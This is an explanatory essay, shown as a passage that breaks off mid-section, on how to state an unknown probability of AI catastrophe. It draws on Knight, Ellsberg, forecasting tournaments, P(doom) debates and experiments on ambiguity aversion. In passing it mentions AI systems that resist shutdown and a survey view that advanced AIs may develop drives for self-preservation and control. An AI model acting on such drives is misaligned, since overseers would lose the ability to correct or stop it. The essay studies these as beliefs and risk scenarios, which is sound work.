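# Communicating an unknown risk of AI catastrophe: deep uncertainty, ambiguity and public response

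## What does it mean that no probability is defensible?

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Researchers' estimates of its probability vary widely, and some researchers decline to give a number because they think nobody could defend one. Economists and statisticians have argued for about a century, since before AI was a field, over whether every uncertain event has a probability and what to do about an event that seems to lack one. Defending a probability means giving reasons to prefer it to other values, such as showing why the answer is 5% rather than 1% or 30%. Someone who says no probability is defensible is claiming that no number has adequate support, which leaves open whether the event is likely.

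### Risk and uncertainty

The usual starting point is the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which describes three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is calculation. The six faces of a perfect die are alike, so each has a one in six chance. The second is counting past cases. Nobody can calculate the chance that a house will burn down, but an insurer can count how many similar houses burned in past years. The third, which Knight called an estimate, is for cases that allow neither method. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has no similar cases to count because his situation is so unlike any other. He weighs what he can and forms an opinion.

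Knight proposed the word "risk" for cases where the odds are measurable and "uncertainty" for cases where they are not. The difference matters in practice because a business can spread a risk. Champagne makers lose a steady proportion of their bottles to bursting, so they add the loss to the price. Uncertainty does not average out in this way. However, Knight did not think the boundary was sharp, because nothing is wholly unique and anyone who accepts a loose enough resemblance can put together a class of comparable cases. The looser the resemblance, the less reliable the resulting number.

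Knight also noticed that the manufacturer estimates both the outcome and how far to trust that estimate. What he does depends on both. In current terms, these judgements concern likelihood, which is how probable someone thinks an outcome is, and evidence quality, which is how much good and consistent evidence supports that opinion.

Knight's view faces a strong objection. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that a person's degree of belief is the extent to which they will act on it, so a belief of one third is a readiness to bet at odds of 2 to 1. People can bet on anything, including events with no statistics behind them. The statistician Leonard Savage later set out rules for consistent choice and proved that anyone who follows them chooses as if they had assigned probabilities to events. If Savage's rules are the right standard, Knight's kind of uncertainty does not exist, and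 an expert who says "I have no probability" either has one and has not worked it out, or is choosing inconsistently.

### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg answered with a thought experiment. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. One urn holds exactly 50 of each colour. You don't know the mixture in the other, which could have anything from no red balls to 100. You bet on a colour, draw one ball from an urn, and win $100 if the colour matches.

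Most people say that within either urn they do not care which colour they bet on. But they would rather draw from the known urn whether they are betting on red or on black.

Let p be the chance that a ball from the unknown urn is red. Someone who prefers the known urn for a bet on red behaves as if p were below 50%. The same person prefers the known urn for black too, so they behave as if 1 − p, the chance of black from the unknown urn, were also below 50%. That would put p above 50%. No number is both below and above 50%, so no single probability describes these choices. The same is true of the minority who prefer the unknown urn for both colours, because p and 1 − p would both have to be above 50%.

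Ellsberg used a second urn to test one of Savage's rules directly. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Yellow wins in both of the new bets, so under Savage's rule adding it should not change the order of preference. The urn is useful because it mixes known and unknown chances. The chance of red is exactly one third and that of "black or yellow" exactly two thirds, but the chance of black alone could be anywhere from zero to two thirds.

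There is a good argument that the common choice is a mistake. A person who is free to choose the colour can toss a fair coin to decide between red and black. Whatever the share p of red balls in the unknown urn, the chance of winning is then half of p plus half of 1 − p, which is always 50%, so the unknown urn is as good as the known one. Ellsberg mentioned this tactic only in a footnote, and his own version of the bets rules it out by fixing the colour in advance.

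Ellsberg's evidence that people stand by their choices was informal. He asked colleagues, many of them leading decision theorists, how they would bet, and gave them time to reconsider. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to Savage's rules. Others, including Savage himself, broke the rules and stood by their choices. Hypothetical choices by a handful of theorists cannot show how the public behaves, but it is hard to argue that these theorists misunderstood the rules.

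In the paper's abstract, Ellsberg described the choosers as acting conservatively, not expecting the worst but acting as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies. Later writers use the term ambiguity aversion for a preference for a known chance over an unknown one when there is no reason to think the unknown one is worse. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) found this preference for moderate chances of a gain, but not for losses or small chances of a gain.

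A person can still call the chance of red in the unknown urn 50% and bet accordingly, as Samuelson did. But the experiment shows that this number leaves out something many careful people want to take into account.

### Ambiguity and deep uncertainty

A choice depends on how good or bad the outcomes are and how likely they are. Ellsberg argued that it also depends on ambiguity, which is determined by the amount, type and reliability of the information about likelihood and by whether the sources agree. Ambiguity is high when several sets of probabilities all look reasonable and a person has little confidence in any one of them. It can be high even when there is plenty of information, if that information conflicts. His examples of ambiguous cases included the results of research and development and the performance of a new president.

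Ambiguity is less than complete ignorance. The person facing the second urn knows that a third of the balls are red, so they can rule out any set of probabilities in which the chance of drawing red isn't one third. But they have no good way to choose among the sets that remain.

Policy analysts use a broader term, deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term planning, applies it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into the model, or how to value the possible outcomes. With AI, people could disagree about how a system acquires its goals in training (models), the chance that a particular safeguard fails (probabilities), or how bad it would be for humans to lose control permanently but live comfortably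 afterwards (values). Ellsberg's urns raise only the question about probabilities, because everyone knows how drawing a ball works and wants the $100.

Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, also point out that deep uncertainty sounds like a condition that is either present or absent, while ambiguity comes in degrees. They measure ambiguity by how far apart the competing probability estimates are. They also note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, rates its "confidence" in a finding separately from the finding's likelihood.

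### A coin of unknown bias

A single number can hide how much evidence lies behind it. A laboratory has tossed one coin 10,000 times and counted 5,000 heads. Another coin is bent, and nobody has ever tossed it. A sensible person might put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% for both. That figure is a well-established property of the tested coin, but for the bent coin it means only that the person can think of no reason to favour heads over tails. The bent coin's real chance of heads could be 20% or 90%.

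The difference hardly matters on a single toss for a small stake, but it shows up over several tosses. If every possible degree of bias in the bent coin is equally plausible, the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 11, compared with roughly 1 in 1,000 for the tested coin. After ten heads, the forecast of heads on the next toss rises from 50% to about 92% for the bent coin but stays at 50% for the tested coin. A person who heard only "50%" for each coin would not know that one of the forecasts could change so much after ten tosses.

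The coins also illustrate the difference between randomness and ignorance. No matter how many times the laboratory tosses the tested coin, it cannot predict the next toss, and that part of the uncertainty is randomness. Uncertainty about the bent coin's bias is ignorance, because the bias is fixed and enough tosses would reveal it. Small samples may not reassure people much, though. Ellsberg reported that after people had seen two or four balls from the unknown urn, half of them red, they were a little more willing to bet on it but would still pay much less to draw from it than from the known one.

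The bent coin has two faces, so 50% is a natural place to begin, but a question about AI catastrophe has no such symmetry. The principle of insufficient reason assigns equal probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. If the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is 50%. Splitting the first into "catastrophe through misuse" and "catastrophe through loss of control" raises it to two thirds. The answer therefore depends on how a person happens to list the possibilities.

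### Four things "nobody knows" can mean

People say "nobody knows" in several different situations, and a listener may be unable to tell which one the speaker means. The examples below are invented.

In shared ignorance, experts agree that they do not know. For example, ten AI researchers might be asked whether a system far more capable than today's would still accept correction once it could avoid it. All ten might reply that no existing test could settle the question.

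In expert conflict, each expert gives a different answer. One researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century below 1%, and another, who has read the same papers, puts it at 40%. Neither would say "I don't know", but a journalist summing up their dispute concludes that nobody knows. Ellsberg counted both widely differing expectations and scarce or unreliable information as signs of ambiguity, so his concept covers this situation as well as the panel's.

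A wide range is different again. Suppose a team of forecasters agrees that the chance is somewhere between 1% and 20%. That is informative, because it excludes both one in a million and 60%. Reporting the two quarrelling researchers' estimates as "between 1% and 40%" would look similar, but neither of them believes that the chance might be anywhere in between.

Finally, some outcomes may not have occurred to anyone. Knight allowed for events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement, and Lempert and colleagues warn that forces hard to imagine from today's experience may dominate the long-term future. An analyst might list ways AI could cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pathogen, an attack on power grids or a system that resists being shut down, and estimate the chance of each. Even if every estimate were right, the total would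 leave out any route nobody had thought of.

### Unknown, unlikely and impossible

None of these situations makes a catastrophe improbable. In the urn of 100 balls, drawing red is impossible if someone has counted the balls and found no red ones, and unlikely if they found one. If nobody has looked inside, the chance of drawing red is unknown, because the urn could hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100. Nobody can call the draw impossible, unlikely or likely without a count, so an unknown risk doesn't justify reassurance or alarmist numbers.

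In ordinary speech the three are easily confused. "There is no evidence that AI will wipe out humanity" might mean that researchers have looked for the danger and found little sign of it, or that no one has found a way to look. Kopp and colleagues describe the same difficulty in climate scientists' work on the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that the ice sheet might break up, and wrote that there was no way to know whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. The first three IPCC assessments nevertheless described a large Antarctic contribution to sea-level rise within a century as unlikely or very unlikely, and left rapid changes in the ice sheets out of their tables of projections.

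## Is AI catastrophe a case where no probability can be defended?

In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford (2026) quotes both men in *The problem with P(doom)* and asks what a sensible estimate would look like. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

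Some researchers say no available number is good enough to act on. Others say that anyone who acts is already relying on a number and might as well state it. People between these positions would give a range.

### The case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) object to these probabilities only as a basis for public policy. They don't mind academics forecasting AI risk or companies using the forecasts, and they largely agree that a unique event can have a probability in principle. But they argue that a government that restricts people, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them reasons that a sceptic could accept. If someone announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without asking for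 the evidence.

A forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or their own judgement, which is close to Knight's list of ways to arrive at one. Past cases help only if they are similar enough to the one in question to form a reference class. Insurers have one in their past claims. Reference classes are harder to find for political events, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, argues that they exist. No country had ever left the eurozone, but a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

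People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans and whether humans would lose control of it. They accept that how well a reference class fits is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct one.

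A theory can help people estimate the probability of an event that has never been observed. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain's computing power, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

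That leaves judgement, and judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on earlier questions) spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports a December 2024 survey of researchers with a similar spread. A quarter put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter at 25% or more.

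Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new preface in which they judge current estimates to be no more rigorous than those of 2024.

### Can a good record vouch for a forecast?

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate might still defend it by pointing to a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think this defense fails for extinction, partly for a mathematical reason and partly because skill at predicting elections doesn't necessarily carry over to such a different event.

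Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that they report 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the truthful forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

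The numbers are so large because the two forecasters disagree on only one question in a hundred. On those questions the truthful forecaster's average advantage under the logarithmic rule is about 0.01, or about 0.0001 over all questions. Luck moves the score on a single question by around 0.3. Averaging over N questions divides the effect of luck by the square root of N, so it takes about ten million forecasts to reduce that effect to the size of the advantage, and several times more to tell the forecasters apart with confidence.

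However, the result depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for a hundred independent disasters, and none happens. If each had a 10% chance, the odds of this would be about 1 in 38,000, so a forecaster who said 10% for each was almost certainly wrong. If each had a 1% chance, none would happen 37% of the time. A record could therefore expose someone who habitually says 10% when the truth is far lower, but 1% and one in a million would be hard to distinguish using such a record.

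Tetlock is involved in a project that could supply such questions, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. According to Harford, it uses AI forecasters to predict AI-caused disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. Their forecasts for the chance of AI killing around a billion people are below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People can score the forecasts of smaller disasters against what happens. But nobody knows whether small AI disasters are informative about the chance of a permanent loss of human control. Small asteroids are informative about large ones because scientists can model how size relates to frequency.

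### The betting argument

Defenders of subjective probability start from Ramsey's idea that the bets a person will accept show how strongly they believe something. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an AI-enabled attack cuts off a large city's power for a day before the end of next year. Someone who will pay at most $5 for it is treating the chance of such an attack as 5%.

Suppose the same person thinks a ticket on the opposite outcome, which pays $100 if no such attack happens, is worth $85, and will sell either ticket at the price they named. A trader buys both for $90. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person pays the trader $100 and loses $10 whatever happens. If the two prices added up to more than $100, the trader could profit by selling both tickets to the person instead. The person avoids a certain loss only if the prices add up to $100, just as the probabilities of an event and its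 opposite add up to 100%.

Governments face choices that work in the same way. In an invented case, a safety test for new AI systems costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of whatever risk of catastrophe exists. The government treats a catastrophe as a loss of $10 trillion. If the risk is 1%, the test is worth a tenth of 1% of $10 trillion, which is $10 billion, or ten times its cost. It breaks even at a risk of 0.1%. Even if no probability can be defended, a minister still has to decide whether to require the test. Requiring it means acting as if the risk were above 0.1%, and not requiring it means acting as if the risk were lower.

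This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that refusing to give a number is neutral, but a decision shows only which side of a threshold someone's probability is on. The minister would make the same decision at 0.2% and at 40%. Likewise, someone who keeps paying into a pension has shown only that they don't regard extinction before retirement as close to certain.

A person can also decline to trade. Someone who thinks the chance of the power cut is between 1% and 20% might buy the ticket for up to $1, sell it for $20 or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. No trader can guarantee a profit from them, so they can be consistent without picking a single number. This is the basic idea of imprecise probability, which uses a range or set of probabilities where Savage's theory uses one.

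Declining can also mean missing a sure gain. If that person is offered the ticket on a power cut for $5, they refuse because it might be worth only $1. If they are later offered the opposite ticket for $90, they refuse again because it might be worth only $80. Together, the two tickets cost $95 and always pay $100, so by judging each offer separately, the person has turned down a certain $5 profit. Someone who knows both offers are coming can avoid this mistake by judging them together, but policymakers rarely know what choices they will face next.

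Extinction raises two further problems. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so any odds have to come from choices such as the minister's, which depend on both the probability and the value of what is at stake. Counting the loss of all future generations can also make policy depend on differences between tiny probabilities, where a forecasting record helps least. If the government counted that loss and put the catastrophe at a thousand times $10 trillion, the test would break even at a risk of one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

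The betting argument is also about consistency. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% can both be consistent, and one person's consistency gives the other no reason to change their estimate. The argument therefore supports having a probability but doesn't show that any particular one can be defended.

### Do numbers expose disagreement?

Another argument for stating numbers, besides the one from betting, is that words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people, and a number can reveal a disagreement that the words hide. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would reserve "techno-optimist" for a figure about a thousand times lower, tell the story to show that people interpret the same number very differently. But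 it can equally support stating numbers, because nobody would have discovered that difference if Khan had given only the word.

A number does this only if everyone attaches it to the same event and the same deadline. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reported that an Anthropic whistleblower put the chance of human extinction by 2030 at more than 10%. L’Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* gave the former Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon's figure as 10% within ten years. The two outlets appear to be reporting the same warning with deadlines about six years apart. Specialists can also misstate what a number refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, published chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress without the necessary qualification, since its survey had asked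 what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario in 2030. The institute agreed to correct the report after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, pointed out the problem.

It also matters whether an estimate already accounts for efforts to prevent the disaster. One of Hanania's readers suggested that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to curb the technology, in which case their low estimates are no argument against regulation. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes is well defined. It is hard to say what "nobody intervenes" would mean for AI, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a usable product.

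Even when experts mean the same thing, a single figure from each of them leaves out how uncertain that expert is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across the panel's questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

Some social scientists think asking for probabilities is the wrong approach. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that it hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion normal in science. They analysed answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave in mid-2024, and only 3% named existential risk when asked what worried them most. The other 97% did not necessarily think the risk was small, since a researcher can worry most about misinformation and still put the chance of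 extinction at 5%.

### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind experts' differing estimates of the risk. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Their answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one cluster tended to think that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that humans can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Respondents in the other cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

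Safety researchers were much more doubtful than academics that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, averaging 1.29 against 2.93 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). There were only about ten safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme, so the exact gap means little. But the pattern suggests that many experts give different probabilities because they disagree about how the systems will work, so the deep uncertainty is about models as well as probabilities.

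Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Of Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and those who knew more about it were less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field gave respondents a short article about AI risk, their views barely changed.

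Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Apparently, people can agree that a risk deserves attention while disagreeing about almost everything they would use to estimate its probability.

### What recent forecasts got right

If subjective probabilities are worth having, forecasters should do reasonably well on questions that have since been resolved. The evidence is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. An AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across that question and three others on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an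 average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% for the experts. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

The institute's most important finding for P(doom) was that accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risk. Participants who thought extinction fairly likely were about as accurate as those who thought it very unlikely. The scores therefore could not show whose estimate to trust, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. However, 38 questions is a small number, and more answers are due in 2030.

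The experts' forecasts of AI progress did not improve much afterwards. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel about a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The evidence for this is limited, because GPT-5.2's score came from solving 5 problems out of 15.

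A later check gave a similar result. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

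Forecasters who expect fast progress have done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. They forecast a score of 40% on a hard mathematics benchmark, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts of effects outside the laboratory were much less accurate. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

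Forecasters can therefore make useful predictions about AI a year or two ahead, and scoring those predictions has shown that experts tend to underestimate progress. But this doesn't show that experts also underestimate the chance of catastrophe. More capable systems could be more dangerous, but whether people would lose control of them is a separate question, and no one has yet scored a forecast of it.

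### Ranges, and talking across the disagreement

Imprecise probability suits someone who accepts that choices imply odds and that the evidence cannot determine them. Such a person might put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century between 1% and 20% and then ask which decisions would be the same across the whole range. Buying the minister's $1 billion test is one, because the test is worth the money at any risk above 0.1%. A $50 billion version would break even at 5%, which is inside the range, so the range would not settle whether to buy it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Another of their readers replied that the policies should also hold up if the risk is high.

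A range is easier to defend than a single number because it claims less, but its endpoints still need reasons. A critic who asks why the answer is 5% and not 1% can also ask why the range stops at 1% and not at one in a million. There are other ways to express partial ignorance in numbers, including the pair that evidence theory calls Belief and Plausibility.

In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) contrasts two sets of conversational norms. Under inside-view norms, people report what their own model of the world implies. Under Knightian norms, they first adjust for the possibility that the model has flaws or gaps they cannot see. Someone following these norms who cannot imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might still put the chance at 10% or 30%, because imagination is a poor guide to the subject. The adjustment can raise or lower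 an estimate.

In Ngo's example, one person says their credence, or degree of belief, in an AI catastrophe is 90%. The listener assumes that this figure already allows for unknown flaws, and finds it absurd that anyone could be so sure about something unprecedented. The two argue about whether such confidence is possible and never get to the reasons for it. Ngo thinks this happened in his own debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that AI will probably kill everyone.

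Ngo advises speakers to make claims that listeners can examine however much allowance they make for the unknown. "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" is a claim about the speaker's model, and two listeners can discuss it even if one would turn it into a 10% risk and the other into 90%. If speakers do give a number, Ngo wants them to add that it would change under a different view of Knightian uncertainty. He concedes that this slightly reduces rhetorical force.

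Some of Ngo's readers doubted that rewording would help much, since many sceptics disagree about how much anyone can know and have not simply misunderstood. Another said that being unable to predict AI made him more pessimistic, because it is hard to make a technology safe if nobody can foresee when it will gain basic abilities. Both objections are fair, but Ngo claims only that the philosophical dispute can wait while people discuss what might go wrong.

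Ngo also thinks an ideal report might include a share for the unknown, such as "30% true, 20% false, 50% unknown" (the figures are illustrative). But he admits that people, himself included, often add the unknown share to whichever side does not carry the burden of proof. If that burden falls on those who predict catastrophe, listeners may treat the report as 30% for and 70% against, and so be reassured by the 50% that was unknown.

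### What each position allows a speaker to say

Someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor can honestly tell the public that no known method gives a reliable figure for the risk, and that nobody's record shows whose estimate to believe, but would need separate evidence to call the risk negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to making such an unsupported claim themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, since that is also a judgement about likelihood. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher interviewed by The Irish Times, has a similar difficulty. She thinks predictions of AI catastrophe vary so much because "we are clueless", but also that the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth.

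Someone who accepts subjective probability can say "my own estimate is 10% within ten years", provided they name the event and say whether they assume governments will act. They should add that the figure is a judgement and that other informed people put it far lower. Hinton's two remarks are consistent on this view, because 10% can be his opinion about likelihood while "nobody really knows" describes how little evidence supports it. Saying that experts have calculated a 10% chance would be misleading, because it implies that the number came from a tested method like an insurer's.

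A speaker who prefers a range can say "I can't narrow it down further than 1% to 20%, and this precaution is worth taking anywhere in that range". They need to say whether the range reflects one person's uncertainty or disagreement between people. If they cannot defend even the ends of the range, they can follow Ngo and describe how they think a catastrophe could happen, what they expect would prevent it, and what would change their mind.

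## Do people fear an unknown chance more than a known one?

People do not always avoid an unknown chance in favor of a known one. Most of the people Ellsberg asked would rather bet on an urn with known odds, but his bets offered a win of $100 at what looked like even chances. Later experimenters varied the chance, and whether people stood to win or lose, and found that the preference for known odds did not always hold. An AI catastrophe would be a loss, and most experts who give a number put its chance well below one half, so Ellsberg's result may not show that people would be frightened to hear that nobody knows the chance.

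### Measuring a dislike of unknown odds

The simplest way to measure attitudes to ambiguity is to offer a single choice between two bags of red and blue chips. As with Ellsberg's urns, half the chips in one bag are red and the mixture in the other is unknown. People who take the known bag may be ambiguity averse, and those who take the unknown one may be ambiguity seeking, which means they prefer an unknown chance to a known one. But people with no preference also have to take one of the bags, so the choice may not reflect a preference, and it doesn't show how strong a preference is.

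To measure how strong ambiguity aversion is, the experimenter changes the number of red chips in the known bag until you think the two bags are equally good. The chance of drawing red from the known bag at that point is your matching probability. If a known 40% chance of winning $20 is as good to you as the unknown bag, you are ambiguity averse, because you act as if not knowing the mixture lowered your chance of winning from 50% to 40%. For losses, aversion raises the matching probability above 50%, so someone who would accept a known 60% chance of losing $20 to avoid the unknown bag is also averse.

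### Gains, losses and small chances

Earlier experiments had suggested that people tend to avoid the unknown bag when they have a moderate chance of a gain, as in Ellsberg's bets, or a small chance of a loss, and to prefer it when they have a small chance of a gain or a moderate chance of a loss. Kocher and colleagues took their prediction of this fourfold pattern from earlier work, including Trautmann and van de Kuilen's survey of the experiments, *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015).

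The pattern makes intuitive sense. A known 10% chance of losing is fairly good, and an unknown chance could be at most 10 points better but up to 90 points worse. Someone with a known 50% chance of losing has less to lose by choosing the unknown bag and may hope that it offers better odds. If the pattern held for AI, hearing that the odds are unknown would alarm people who had thought catastrophe unlikely and relieve people who had thought it as likely as not.

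Kocher and colleagues tested all four cases in a single design, with 289 of their 501 participants. Everyone started with €20 and faced only one kind of bet. In the moderate-chance bets, the unknown bag held chips of at most two colours, so a neutral person would put the chance of drawing their own colour at 50%. In the small-chance bets it held up to ten colours, which lowers that estimate to 10%. Participants picked their colour before they heard anything about the bets, so they had no reason to suspect that the experimenters had rigged the bag against them. They then chose between the unknown bag and an equivalent known one, and afterwards completed a list of nine choices that gave their matching probability.

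The table shows how many people took the unknown bag in the direct choice. The last column excludes people whose matching probability was so close to 50% or 10% that they may have had no preference.

| Bet | Predicted attitude | Took the unknown bag, all participants | Took the unknown bag, clear preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | Averse | 38.9% | 15.4% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | Seeking | 47.9% | 64.7% |
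| 10% chance of winning €20 | Seeking | 57.7% | 71.4% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | Averse | 63.0% | 28.0% |

Participants as a whole showed aversion to the unknown chance only when betting on a 50% chance of winning. Their direct choices are weak evidence of this, because a split at least that uneven would happen about 8% of the time if everyone chose at random, though their matching probabilities were also slightly but reliably below 50%. For the 10% chance of losing, the closest of the four bets to how most experts see AI catastrophe, a majority chose the unknown bag, which is the opposite of the prediction.

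Between 63% and 78% of the people in each group were close to neutral. Without them the fourfold pattern appears clearly, but each group then has only 17 to 26 members. The results are most puzzling for a small chance of a loss. Of the 25 people with a clear preference, 18 avoided the unknown bag, and the median matching probability in this group was 15%, well above the neutral 10%. Of the other 48, about 39 took the unknown bag, when only about half would have if they were indifferent. Apparently a minority disliked the unknown chance a good deal and a larger group slightly preferred it. The journal version of the study, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2018), has a milder title but describes the same mix of neutrality and ambiguity seeking for losses and small chances.

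*Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* describes an experiment that measured matching probabilities in the general population. People showed some aversion to unknown odds, and they also treated uncertain likelihoods as closer to fifty-fifty than they were. For example, a person who gave 80% of the weight to their own estimate and 20% to an even chance would turn 1% into 10.8% and 10% into 18%, while 50% would stay the same. Such a person would overrate both unlikely prizes and unlikely disasters, which fits the prediction for small chances. If listeners hear "nobody knows" as "it could go either way", the message could raise a low estimate of AI risk by a lot, though nobody in this experiment was judging a catastrophe.

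In the same experiment, people with a stronger pull towards fifty-fifty were less likely to own shares or a private business, but ambiguity aversion was only weakly related to owning shares. Trautmann and van de Kuilen's survey also found mixed results on whether attitudes measured in the laboratory are related to behaviour outside it, so a person's choice between two bags is at best a rough guide to how they will react to a real danger.

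### Does the dislike depend on a comparison?

Ellsberg's colleagues considered both urns together. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, proposed that this comparison produces the aversion. According to their comparative ignorance hypothesis, people find an unknown chance unattractive when they see it next to a clearer one or compare themselves with somebody who knows more. People who consider the unknown chance alone estimate how likely it is, and the vagueness hardly bothers them.

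In their first test, 141 Stanford undergraduates named the most they would pay for a ticket that could pay $100, depending on a draw from a bag of poker chips. Some students priced tickets for two bags, one with 50 red and 50 black chips and one with an unknown mixture. On average they would pay $24.34 for the known bag and $14.85 for the unknown one. Other students saw only one of the bags, and they offered about the same for either, $17.94 for the known bag and $18.42 for the unknown one.

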